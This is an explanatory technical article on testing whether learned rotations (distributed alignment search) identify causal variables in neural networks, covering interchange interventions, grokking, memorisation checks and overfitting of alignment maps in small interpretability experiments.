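# Testing learned causal variables on held-out interventions in small interpretability experiments

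## What is claimed when a learned rotation is called causal?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computation inside it. A network turns an input into an output through successive layers of numbers, called activations. A researcher with a copy of the network can read and overwrite every activation, but the activations aren't labeled with what they represent. For example, a network trained to compare shapes may compute at some layer whether the first two shapes match. The result may be spread over dozens of activations rather than stored in one, and each of those activations may also carry part of something else.

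One way to look for such a spread-out quantity is to train a rotation of the activation vector to align the quantity with a few of the rotated coordinates. The researcher then copies those coordinates from one input's run into another's. If the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts, researchers usually conclude that the network stores the quantity in those coordinates and that they help cause its answer. But the rotation was trained to produce exactly this change, so the change alone is weaker evidence than it seems.

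### Information in the activations and information in use

The word "causal" marks a contrast with an older method, probing. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence's main verb, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on fresh examples, the activations contain that information, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access.

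*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network small enough to work through by hand, which takes three integers i, j and k and outputs their sum. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, respectively. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but that unit's output weight is zero, so changing its value would not change the network's output.

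Trained networks can also contain information that they don't need for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe on one such model still recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a comparable model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. When the same kind of model started with random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, probe accuracy was about 61%, so most of the tense information came from the pretrained vectors, and its presence gives no reason to think that the model needed it.

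The mismatch can occur in either direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe recovered the count from the activations at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, but copying in those activations from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at the same positions, but copying the activations changed the answer. The study used one trained model and about twenty image pairs, which is enough to show that the mismatch occurs but is weak evidence of how common it is.

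The separation is less clean in a nine-billion-parameter language model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the model's activations into many sparsely active features and ranked them twice, once by alignment with a truthfulness probe and once by influence on the model's true-or-false answer. The top hundred features in each ranking had twelve in common. Removing sixteen features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, while removing sixteen that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%. On held-out statements, with somewhat larger sets, the figures were 12% and 8.5%. The features aligned mainly with the probe therefore had less influence on the model's answers, but still had some.

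### Interchange interventions

Testing whether a network uses a quantity requires changing that quantity and comparing the result with a prediction. The prediction comes from a high-level causal model, which is the hypothesised algorithm written as variables and the rules that compute them. For a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, one candidate model computes the intermediate variable S = x + y and then outputs S + z.

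Geiger and colleagues use this case in their 2021 paper to explain the basic experiment. The algorithm outputs 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3). The intervention replaces S with the value it takes on the source input (4, 5, 6), which is 4 + 5 = 9, and leaves z = 3 in place. The output becomes 12, which is the counterfactual label for the pair.

The same operation on the network is called an interchange intervention. The researcher picks a location that might hold S, runs the network on both inputs, replaces the base run's activations at that location with those from the source run, and then runs the remaining layers. An output of 12 is consistent with the hypothesis. An output of 6 would mean that the location made no difference on this pair, and an output of 15, the source's own answer, would suggest that the location carried the whole sum.

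In the small network with output weights 0, 1 and 0, swapping the unit that holds i + j gives 6, and swapping the one that holds the full sum gives 15. No single unit gives 12, the result the two-step algorithm predicts. The algorithm therefore does not correctly describe what any single unit does, even though the network adds perfectly and a probe finds the partial sum perfectly.

For the algorithm to describe the network exactly, the two outputs must agree on every ordered pair of inputs. Real networks seldom manage that, and researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) instead, the share of base-source pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the counterfactual label:

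IIA = (pairs on which the two outputs agree) / (all pairs tested)

Each intervention uses an ordered pair of inputs, so n inputs allow n² interventions, and Geiger and colleagues could run a million from a sample of 1,000 sentence pairs. They tested a language model fine-tuned on logical inference and also trained probes at the same locations. The probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location, but the interventions found it in a causally relevant form at only a few.

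### A network that needs a rotation

These early experiments swapped whole activations or groups of them, on the assumption that each variable has its own neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a two-unit network to show how that assumption can fail.

The task is Boolean conjunction: given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, answer true only if both are 1. The high-level causal model copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, and outputs "V₁ and V₂". The network has two hidden units and no non-linearity between its layers. Its first layer rotates the input vector by 20 degrees:

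h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

It then adds the two units with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.8, and its answer is true if the total exceeds zero. The four possible inputs give these values:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
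| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network is right on all four. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ holds V₁ and tests the guess with (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes 1, V₂ stays 1, and the counterfactual label is true. In the network, the first unit becomes 0.60 and the second stays at 0.94, so the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8, or about −0.26, and the network outputs false.

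The problem is the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees undoes the first layer and recovers the two inputs exactly, one on each axis. If the researcher makes the swap in these coordinates and then rotates forward again, the hidden vector becomes (0.60, 1.28), which the network also produces for (1, 1), and the answer is true. The same holds for every other pair, so the IIA is 100%. The network does encode V₁, but along a direction that involves both hidden units.

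Across all sixteen ordered pairs, the bad guess, with its raw swap of h₁, fails only on the pair just described, so its IIA is 15/16, or about 94%. In twelve pairs, the counterfactual label is the same as the network's ordinary answer to the base input. It differs in the other four, and the bad guess gets three of those right. One failure is enough to refute an exact claim, but a reader who saw only "94%" might well mistake the wrong alignment for a nearly perfect one.

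### Distributed alignment search

The right rotation is clear from the weights in the conjunction network, but in a trained network nobody knows it beforehand. Geiger and colleagues proposed learning it by gradient descent, a method they named distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS assumes that each variable occupies some linear subspace of the activations (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue). This is a strong assumption, and Laird (2024) states it at the start of *Distributed Alignment Search*, an introduction to the method. If it holds, some rotation will bring the variable into a few coordinates of its own. An invertible re-expression of the activations like this is called an alignment map, and in DAS the map is a rotation.

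Let d be the number of activations in the chosen layer, and let k be the intervention size, the number of rotated coordinates the researcher swaps. One training step for one variable runs as follows.

1. Run the network on the base input and on the source input, and record the activation vectors h_b and h_s at the chosen layer.
2. Rotate both vectors with the current orthogonal matrix R, which turns a vector without changing its length.
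3. Overwrite k coordinates of the rotated base vector with the same k coordinates of the rotated source vector, and keep the other d − k.
4. Rotate the result back, put it in the place of h_b, and let the later layers finish the forward pass.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's output and the counterfactual label, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network now assigns to that label.
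6. Adjust R to reduce this loss. The network's weights and the high-level causal model stay fixed throughout.

The middle steps collapse into one line. If R_k stands for the k rows of R that define the swapped coordinates, then P = R_kᵀR_k is the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace that those rows span, and the new activation vector is

h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

In words: take the difference between source and base, keep the part that lies in the learned subspace, and add it to the base. The same formula, with the product written out, appears in *ReFT* (2024), a paper that turns the operation into a way of fine-tuning language models. Writing y\* for the counterfactual label, the loss over a set of training pairs is

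L(R) = − Σ log p(y\* | base input, with h_b replaced by h_new)

We can check this on the conjunction network, where the subspace for V₁ is the line through (0.94, 0.34). With (0, 1) as base and (1, 0) as source, the difference h_s − h_b is (1.28, −0.60), and its projection onto that line is (0.94, 0.34). Adding this projection to h_b gives (0.60, 1.28), which is again the hidden vector for (1, 1), with the first argument taken from the source and the second from the base.

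In the formula, the output depends only on the subspace, so rotating the k coordinates within it changes nothing, and the experiment cannot support an interpretation of a single coordinate within a larger subspace. The swap does nothing at k = 0 and replaces the whole layer at k = d. In the second case, if everything downstream passes through that layer, the network outputs the source's answer for any R. The loss does not determine which of the interesting values in between to use. In standard DAS the researcher tries several sizes by hand, though Laird describes a later variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size along with the rotation.

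IIA changes only when an answer flips, so it has no useful gradient for training. Cross-entropy is a smooth substitute. It can keep falling after the network gets every training pair right, because the probability on the label can still rise towards one.

The procedure has changed little since 2023. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same rotation and swap with both models frozen. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the procedure to study how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, but learns only the k directions that span the subspace instead of a full rotation.

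### Hierarchical equality

For a trained network, the DAS paper's test case is a task that psychologists have long used to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The correct output is the truth value of

(w = x) = (y = z)

which is true if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues represented each object by a random vector and trained a feed-forward network with three layers on 1.92 million random examples. It reached 100% accuracy, including on vectors that it had never met.

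That accuracy leaves the algorithm open. They considered three candidates, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Both equality relations.** Compute whether w = x and whether y = z, then compare the two results.
- **Left equality only.** Compute whether w = x, and leave y and z as they are until the final step.
- **Identity of the first object.** Carry w forward unchanged and do all the comparing at the end.

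These candidates give the same output on every ordinary input, but interventions can tell them apart. With (A, A, B, B) as the base and (C, C, D, E) as the source, swapping "w = x" leaves the counterfactual label true, because that relation is true in both inputs. Swapping the first object changes the base to (C, A, B, B), so its left pair no longer matches and the label becomes false. Swapping "y = z" also makes the label false, so this base and source cannot distinguish the right-hand relation from the first object, and a proper test needs a varied set of base-source pairs. For the candidate with both relations, the training set also included examples that swap the two variables together, each from its own source.

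In the network's first layer, DAS found near-perfect alignments for both relations but only near-chance scores for the first object. Even a perfect score for "w = x" would not establish that the network had computed the relation, because copying the objects w and x from the source would also copy their relation and produce the same labels. To rule this out, a second rotation was trained inside the learned subspace to find the identity of the first object. This identity was not found in the equality network. In a language model trained on sentence inference, the corresponding check showed that an apparent representation of the relation between two words could be split into representations of the individual words.

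### What a high score may reflect

A researcher who calls a learned subspace causal is usually claiming that its value depends on the input in the same way as the variable's value, and that later layers respond to it as the algorithm responds to the variable. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call these the input-side and output-side components of a feature. Both claims are about the network's ordinary runs, but the evidence comes from runs altered by an intervention. Researchers disagree about how much that evidence supports the claims.

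Recent work contains both positions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to how language models choose pronouns, takes the generous view that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". Sutter and colleagues argue that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account, even when the alignment map is only a rotation. In *Causal Abstraction*, which sets out the general theory behind these experiments, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The cautious reading seems right to us as a default, if only because the IIA offered as evidence is also what training raises through the loss. On a small synthetic task, at least three quite different situations can produce a high IIA.

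One claim is that the network uses the variable. In the hierarchical equality network, this would mean that on every ordinary run some layer computes whether w = x and later layers use the result. Interventions on the subspace would then also work for objects not used to train the rotation, since the network treats those objects in the same way.

Another possibility is that the rotation has merely fitted its training pairs. DAS can't teach a frozen network anything new, but R still has many adjustable directions, and a wide layer contains many that could fit the pairs by chance. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on hierarchical equality. IIA did not rise with small hidden layers, but it did with hidden layers orders of magnitude wider than the sixteen-number input, even though the networks contained no equality computation to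 find. The obvious check is to test the rotation on pairs it has not seen, but Sutter and colleagues stress that some spurious alignments can pass this check too, by exploiting regularities that new pairs share.

The remaining possibility is that the network memorised the task. If a task has only a few dozen possible inputs and the network trained on all of them, it could store the answers and be right every time without computing any intermediate variable. DAS might still find a subspace that sorts the stored cases by the value the variable would have had. The IIA would then be high on any pair of those cases, even pairs withheld from the rotation's training. Geiger and colleagues could set this worry aside for hierarchical equality because random vectors gave them an unlimited supply of objects new to the network. With a few dozen inputs, the researcher has to keep some of them out of the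 network's training from the start.

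## Has the network learned the rule or memorised its examples?

A researcher should rule out memorisation before training any alignment map, because a network that has memorised its examples may contain no variable to find. For example, adding three numbers from 0 to 4 modulo 5 (taking the remainder after dividing the total by 5) has only 125 possible inputs. A network with 125 hidden units could solve this task by assigning one unit to each input and using the output weights to produce the stored answer. Such a network doesn't compute x + y, even if a rotation reaches high IIA on the stored cases.

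Networks in small experiments have more than enough parameters to memorise their examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It had about 400,000 parameters, not counting its embeddings (the trained vectors that represent the input symbols). Many of the tasks were arithmetic tables modulo 97, with at most 97² = 9,409 entries, so the network had more than forty parameters for each entry.

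To check this, a researcher can leave part of the table out of the network's training and record accuracy on both parts as training goes on. Training accuracy alone is not enough because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a lookup table and the rule can both fit every training entry, but only the rule gives the correct values for the held-out entries. These entries are ordinary inputs to the network, separate from the base-source pairs that the researcher later holds out to test an alignment map. A small task has to supply enough inputs for both.

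### Modular addition and grokking

Power and colleagues presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what "5" does only from the equations in which it appears. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to become close to perfect. They called this late generalisation grokking. At step 10,000 of that run, the network had almost perfect training accuracy but showed no sign of having learned the rule.

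The delay depends heavily on the share of the table used for training. On one of Power and colleagues' tasks, combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data (at around 25–30%) raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With more data the delay can vanish. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, or 1,882 entries, because larger shares let the network generalise without it. The absence of a delay is therefore no cause for concern, but a gap between the two curves that never closes is a warning sign. This happened with x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where Power and colleagues trained on up to 95% of the table and the network still only memorised. Intermediate variables such as x³ are obvious from the formula, but there is no reason to expect them in that network.

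Researchers disagree about how much held-out accuracy is enough. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) dates memorisation to the first step with 99% training accuracy and grokking to the first with 90% test accuracy. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) accepts a best held-out accuracy of 70%. That may be enough for counting how often networks grok, but it is too low for an alignment experiment, because a network that gets 30% of unseen inputs wrong will also get many counterfactual labels wrong for reasons unrelated to the variable.

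A random split of the addition table can leak held-out answers into training, because a + b = b + a. For example, 3 + 5 may be in the training part and 5 + 3 in the held-out part. Power and colleagues note that a transformer can easily learn to ignore the order of its inputs. A network that does this and memorises its training examples will get roughly 30% of the held-out entries right after training on 30% of the table, without having learned to add. Keeping both orders of each sum on the same side of the split removes the problem.

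### Restricted and excluded loss

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changes inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 entries in the full table (about 3,830) and keeping the rest for testing. The network fitted the training entries early but generalised only after roughly 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

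The final network adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle, so that sums wrap round by themselves. This is easier to follow modulo 7, where one step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and the number 4 at 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two steps, and 5 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 7. The score (logit) for each candidate answer c is then

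cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is the right answer. The network used five values of w at once, called its key frequencies, each of the form 2πk/113 for a whole number k. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five from the output, the loss rose significantly. When they removed all the other frequencies, it fell.

They then looked for the same frequencies in earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Across the whole table, the logits for any one answer form a 113-by-113 grid, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only a constant and the waves for a + b at the key frequencies are kept. It is low if those waves are enough to solve the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training entries when only the key frequencies are removed. Losing these five frequencies hardly affects a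 memorised table, which is spread over many frequencies, but it makes a network that relies on the rule fail.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

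The middle row matters most for choosing a checkpoint. At epoch 5,000 the test curve looks the same as at epoch 1,400, but the network already contains part of the mechanism that will later solve the task. A network with poor held-out accuracy doesn't yet answer by the rule, but it may already contain the variable. A moderate IIA at such a checkpoint would be hard to interpret, because the memorised answers and the partly formed rule both contribute to the output.

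These two losses are progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the behaviour changes abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Someone about to run DAS usually doesn't know the mechanism yet, so they have to rely on the accuracy curves instead.

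### What later work confirms and revises

Later evidence supports the rotation algorithm. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained fully connected networks on addition modulo 31 with a range of learning rules, and every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of Fourier computation. The number of neurons involved varied widely, however. Standard training used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, while a version that gave each neuron an equally strong learning signal used 254. How widely a computation is spread over neurons is therefore a poor guide to which algorithm the network is using.

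Other outcomes also occur. Ootani studied a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. The networks that generalised had periodic outputs, but their digit embeddings did not form the expected circle. This is one researcher's work on one very small model, but it is enough reason not to assume that a network uses the rotation algorithm just because the task is modular addition.

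The cause of the delay is less settled. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced it to the overall size of the weights, and could induce or eliminate grokking by controlling that size. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* develops this into a causal law. But *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combined the weight size of one run with the weight direction of another, continued training, and found that the delay depended only weakly on which run supplied the weight size. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the delay as a search for the right subspace. Rotating the embeddings towards that subspace at step 30,000 shortened the delay by a factor of 1.4, and doing so at step 5,000 shortened it more. The alignment experiment doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Without a settled explanation,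 though, nobody can reliably predict when a new network will generalise, so the researcher has to keep training and watch the curves.

### Making memorisation harder

Holding out combinations of familiar symbols, as in the addition table, is the simplest way to check that the network hasn't just memorised its examples. It leaves less data for training, and too little data can prevent the network from learning the rule at all. On (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs, Ootani's model generalised in none of ten runs when it trained on about 8% of them and in all of five runs at 40%. The failures at 8% came from a shortage of examples, not a limit on what the model can learn.

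A network that does use the variable can also fail a stricter split. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers on invented facts and on two-step questions built from them. A typical question would be when Barack's wife was born, which requires the intermediate answer "Michelle" (the bridge entity). On new questions made from facts that had appeared in other two-step questions, accuracy became almost perfect after about fifty times as many steps as the network needed to fit the training data. On questions made from facts the network had seen only on their own, accuracy stayed at zero for two million steps. According to their analysis, the lower layers look up the bridge entity and the upper layers look up the second fact, but the upper layers never stored facts that had not served as a second step in training. Failure on such a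 split therefore shows a limit on where the network can apply the rule, but does not prove that it memorised everything.

Holding out whole symbols is an even stricter test, and it only suits some rules. The hierarchical equality network could handle objects that were absent from its training data, since any two vectors either match or don't. In Power's tables, a number that never appeared in training has an embedding that carries no information about which number it is, so having learned addition would not help the network. Even where the rule should transfer, the training data may not be varied enough. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), a network trained on each problem template with only one set of variable names failed when the names changed, and adjusting the weight decay or learning rate did not help. Training with two sets of names per template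 was enough to fix the problem.

Another option is to make the input space too large to store. A bigger modulus does this for a finite table, but in Ootani's experiments, more possible answers generally required training on a larger share of the inputs. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs succeeded modulo 8 and only four modulo 10. Continuous inputs, such as the random vectors for hierarchical equality, make the input space larger still, but then researchers can't check every input. Nanda and colleagues could test all 12,769 sums, while a test on random vectors covers only the kind of vectors the researcher samples.

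Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, discourages a network from memorising answers. In Power's experiments, networks trained with it needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most other changes to training. Nanda's networks grokked only with weight decay or some other regularisation, although Power's well-known division run grokked without any. As Ootani increased weight decay, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20% to 90%, then fell to zero when it became too strong. Weight decay also changes the network being studied. In Sager's standard set-up, it helped leave about 84 of 256 neurons nearly unused.

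Single runs are unreliable, so the researcher also needs to train several networks from different random starting conditions (seeds). Ootani found that changing the number of processor threads, which alters the order of rounding errors, changed whether a network generalised in 49 of 300 matched comparisons. Even with ten seeds, the estimated success rate is uncertain by about 15 to 30 percentage points either way. Each seed also needs its own alignment map, which multiplies the work. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) drops some networks with less than 99% task accuracy before analysing the rest with DAS. Dropping them is sensible if the question is how successful networks solve the task, but the number dropped should appear next to the IIA.

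### Perfect accuracy and several possible algorithms

Suppose the network passes all this and gets every entry in the table right. Memorisation is then an unlikely explanation, but the algorithm is still open. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways of adding on a circle. The Clock algorithm is the one above, which adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm averages the two embedding vectors, which gives a point inside the circle, and then doubles the angle of that point. In the notation of *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), slightly adapted, its logits at one frequency are

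|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on the difference between the inputs. Modulo 7, with w = 2π/7, it equals 1 for 0 + 0 and about 0.22 for 0 + 3. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 in both cases. For an odd modulus the factor is never zero, so both algorithms rank the right answer first on every entry, and accuracy cannot distinguish them. IIA may not distinguish them either if the researcher swaps only the finished sum, because it is based on the network's top answer, regardless of the size of the logits.

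A network can also run a shortcut alongside the general rule. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in 17-line programs such as "b = 8, q = b, z = q". It first learned to guess numbers from the opening lines, reaching 56% accuracy, and later learned to follow the chain of assignments, finishing with test accuracy above 99.9%. Interventions at successive checkpoints showed that the shortcut was still active and that the general mechanism overrode it only where needed. Testing only on base-source pairs where the shortcut works could therefore give the wrong impression of the whole network.

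Grokking may occur without the expected variable. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two-step questions and added extra examples for the second step. The accuracy curve looked like ordinary grokking, but the bridge entity no longer appeared in the middle layers, and the networks later failed to combine new facts with old ones. They looked for the entity with the logit lens, which applies a network's output step to an intermediate activation and reads off the most likely word. The logit lens could miss a variable stored in another form, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it shows why a late jump in test accuracy can't replace the causal test.

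### Interventions before and after generalisation

The obvious experiment is to run the same interchange interventions on one network while it is memorising and again after it has generalised. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Ye and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on two-step questions and copied activations from a source question into a base question. Suppose the source asks when Barack's wife was born and the base asks who employs Anna's brother. If the copied activations hold the bridge entity, Michelle, the network should now name her employer. They counted a swap as successful only if the network gave exactly the predicted answer, so their success rate is an IIA.

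The swaps almost never worked during memorisation. After generalisation they worked, mostly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation ("wife"). Yet during memorisation, the logit lens at the reference layer could already recover 92.1% of the bridge entities for facts that the network had met in two-step questions. The information was therefore present well before the network could use it in the way the algorithm requires. One limitation is that the swaps replaced the whole activation vector at a position. If that vector also carried "Barack" and "wife", copying them would produce the same answers as copying "Michelle". No rotation was trained either, so the experiment doesn't show whether DAS could have found a high-scoring subspace in the memorising network.

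Wang and colleagues had earlier seen a similar change. Replacing the activations that hold the bridge entity had very little effect on the network's answer before grokking and much more afterwards. They used training questions, which the network answered correctly throughout, so the change can't be due to better accuracy. But they counted any change in the answer, whether or not it matched a counterfactual label. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkpoints of a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. At the memorising checkpoint, the attention heads (the components that move information between positions) with a strong effect were scattered over all layers, and by the end they were concentrated in the early and late ones. The paper's score measures a shift towards the source's own answer, which locates the computation but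 does not test a hypothesised variable.

No published study appears to have trained separate DAS rotations on a memorising and a generalising checkpoint of the same network and compared them on held-out pairs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tracks IIA across checkpoints of the Pythia language models but does not make this comparison. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design but a different purpose. It trains a separate rotation, using Boundless DAS, at each of two stages of a language model's later training to find the digit carried in column addition. The interventions succeeded on 1 of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) at one stage and 8 of 64 (12.5%) at the other.

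The missing comparison would take little compute on a small task. With a network like Nanda's, a researcher could take one checkpoint near epoch 1,400, when memorisation is complete, and another after epoch 14,000, when cleanup is over. They could then train a new rotation on each, because the variable's location may have changed between checkpoints, using the same pairs and intervention size. If the memorising checkpoint scored as high as the final one, a high IIA at the end would be poor evidence that the network had learned to use the variable. A checkpoint from the middle of the delay would also be useful, but it can't replace the early one because the network is already learning the rule by then.

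## How does a rotation overfit, and what do its training curves show?

A rotation can fit chance patterns in its training pairs even when the network has learned the rule. This overfitting happens through the choice of subspace, which determines which differences between the source and base activations the swap transfers.

### Fitting pairs without changing the network

A layer with three activations is enough to show the problem. Suppose the network outputs "true" only when the first activation is above zero. The other two don't affect the output and vary between inputs for reasons unrelated to the task. The base activations are (−1, 0, 0), the source activations are (−1, 4, 0), and the counterfactual label is "true". Copying the first activation from the source changes nothing, because it is −1 in both inputs. Copying the second activation, or even the whole layer, leaves the output "false",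 because only the second activation changes.

DAS can instead learn the diagonal direction halfway between the first and second axes. The difference between source and base is (0, 4, 0), which does not affect the network's output by itself. But its projection onto the diagonal is (2, 2, 0), and adding that to the base gives (1, 2, 0), so the first activation becomes positive and the network outputs "true".

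On another pair with the same label, the second activation may differ in the opposite direction. If the source is (−1, −4, 0), the same swap produces (−3, −2, 0), and the answer stays "false". When the second activation is unrelated to the variable, the swap works on new pairs only by chance. A wide layer has many such incidental differences, and a rotation can combine them to fit many training pairs at once. The swap only has to push the activations over the decision boundary, even if no real input would produce the result.

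Labels can also have regularities that are easy to fit. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied Boundless DAS to a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with random weights. The task was to say whether a price fell between two bounds, and the model got almost every question wrong. The learned alignments still reached IIAs of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common label. The subspaces that scored near this level shifted probability towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing the cases that needed each answer. The researchers also found a subspace that shifted probability towards "dog" and "give". When they changed the prompts, IIA fell to 0%.

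### Counting the free parameters

A rotation of d coordinates has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, one for each pair of axes. Many of them have no effect on the swap. Turning the k swapped coordinates among themselves leaves the subspace unchanged, and so does turning the other d − k among themselves. Subtracting both leaves

d(d − 1)/2 − k(k − 1)/2 − (d − k)(d − k − 1)/2 = k(d − k)

With d = 16 and k = 8, the formula gives 120 − 28 − 28 = 64. The table applies the formula to the original DAS experiments by Geiger and colleagues, for a hypothesis with one variable.

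| Task | d | k | Free parameters | Training pairs | Pairs per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 16 | 8 | 64 | 640,000 | 10,000 |
| Hierarchical equality | 32 | 16 | 256 | 640,000 | 2,500 |
| Sentence inference | 768 | 64 | 45,056 | 10,000 | 0.22 |
| Sentence inference | 768 | 256 | 131,072 | 10,000 | 0.08 |

The hierarchical equality rotation has very little capacity to memorise 640,000 pairs, while the largest sentence inference rotation has about thirteen free parameters per pair. The IIAs in the paper's main results were measured on training pairs. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence of a good fit for hierarchical equality, but for sentence inference it could also come from overfitting. The paper's appendix gives more informative evidence for sentence inference because it plots IIA by epoch on unseen pairs as well as training pairs.

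Software usually reports more parameters than k(d − k), because it counts every entry in the matrix. For a layer of 512 activations, the matrix has 262,144 entries, but a two-dimensional subspace has only 2 × 510 = 1,020 free parameters. Parameter counts from different papers are comparable only if the papers count them the same way.

A high parameter count is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the rotation has overfitted. *Boundless DAS*, Wu's (2023) tutorial on the price task, trains 16,777,218 parameters on 8,000 pairs and reaches 96% accuracy on 1,000 new pairs. The stricter count is still high. In the successful runs of Wu and colleagues, each variable occupied 5–10% of the layer's 4,096 coordinates, which gives 0.8 to 1.5 million free parameters, or roughly 100 to 190 for each of the tutorial's training pairs.

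Such a rotation can still generalise, probably for two reasons. First, the later layers are frozen and many changes to the subspace barely affect their output, so much of the rotation's apparent freedom does not help it fit the labels. Second, if the network does use the variable, most training pairs will push the rotation towards the same subspace, while their incidental differences push it towards many different ones. Gradient descent can then find a subspace that generalises, even though others would fit the training pairs equally well.

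The number of training pairs can also be misleading, because many pairs reuse the same inputs. A hundred inputs give 10,000 ordered pairs but only 100 different activation vectors. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), a study of negation in language models, used 108,732 training pairs built from 700 events, or about 155 pairs per event. If the rotation fits a peculiarity of one event, its performance may improve on many of those pairs at once. Researchers should therefore report the number of distinct inputs (or events) alongside the number of pairs.

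### Which curves to plot

The experiment needs three sets of pairs: training pairs for fitting the rotation, validation pairs for decisions such as when to stop training, and held-out pairs for computing the final score. The next section explains how to divide a small set of inputs among them.

The basic plot shows loss and IIA against the number of optimisation steps, for both training and validation pairs. A researcher who saves the rotation at regular intervals can add the held-out curves after making all the choices. Both measures are necessary because they can move in different directions. Suppose the swapped network gets one pair wrong and gives the counterfactual label a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. If training later lowers that probability to 0.001, the loss rises to 6.9, but IIA doesn't change because the answer was already wrong. A rising validation loss with a flat IIA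 can therefore mean that the counterfactual label has become even less probable on pairs the network already got wrong.

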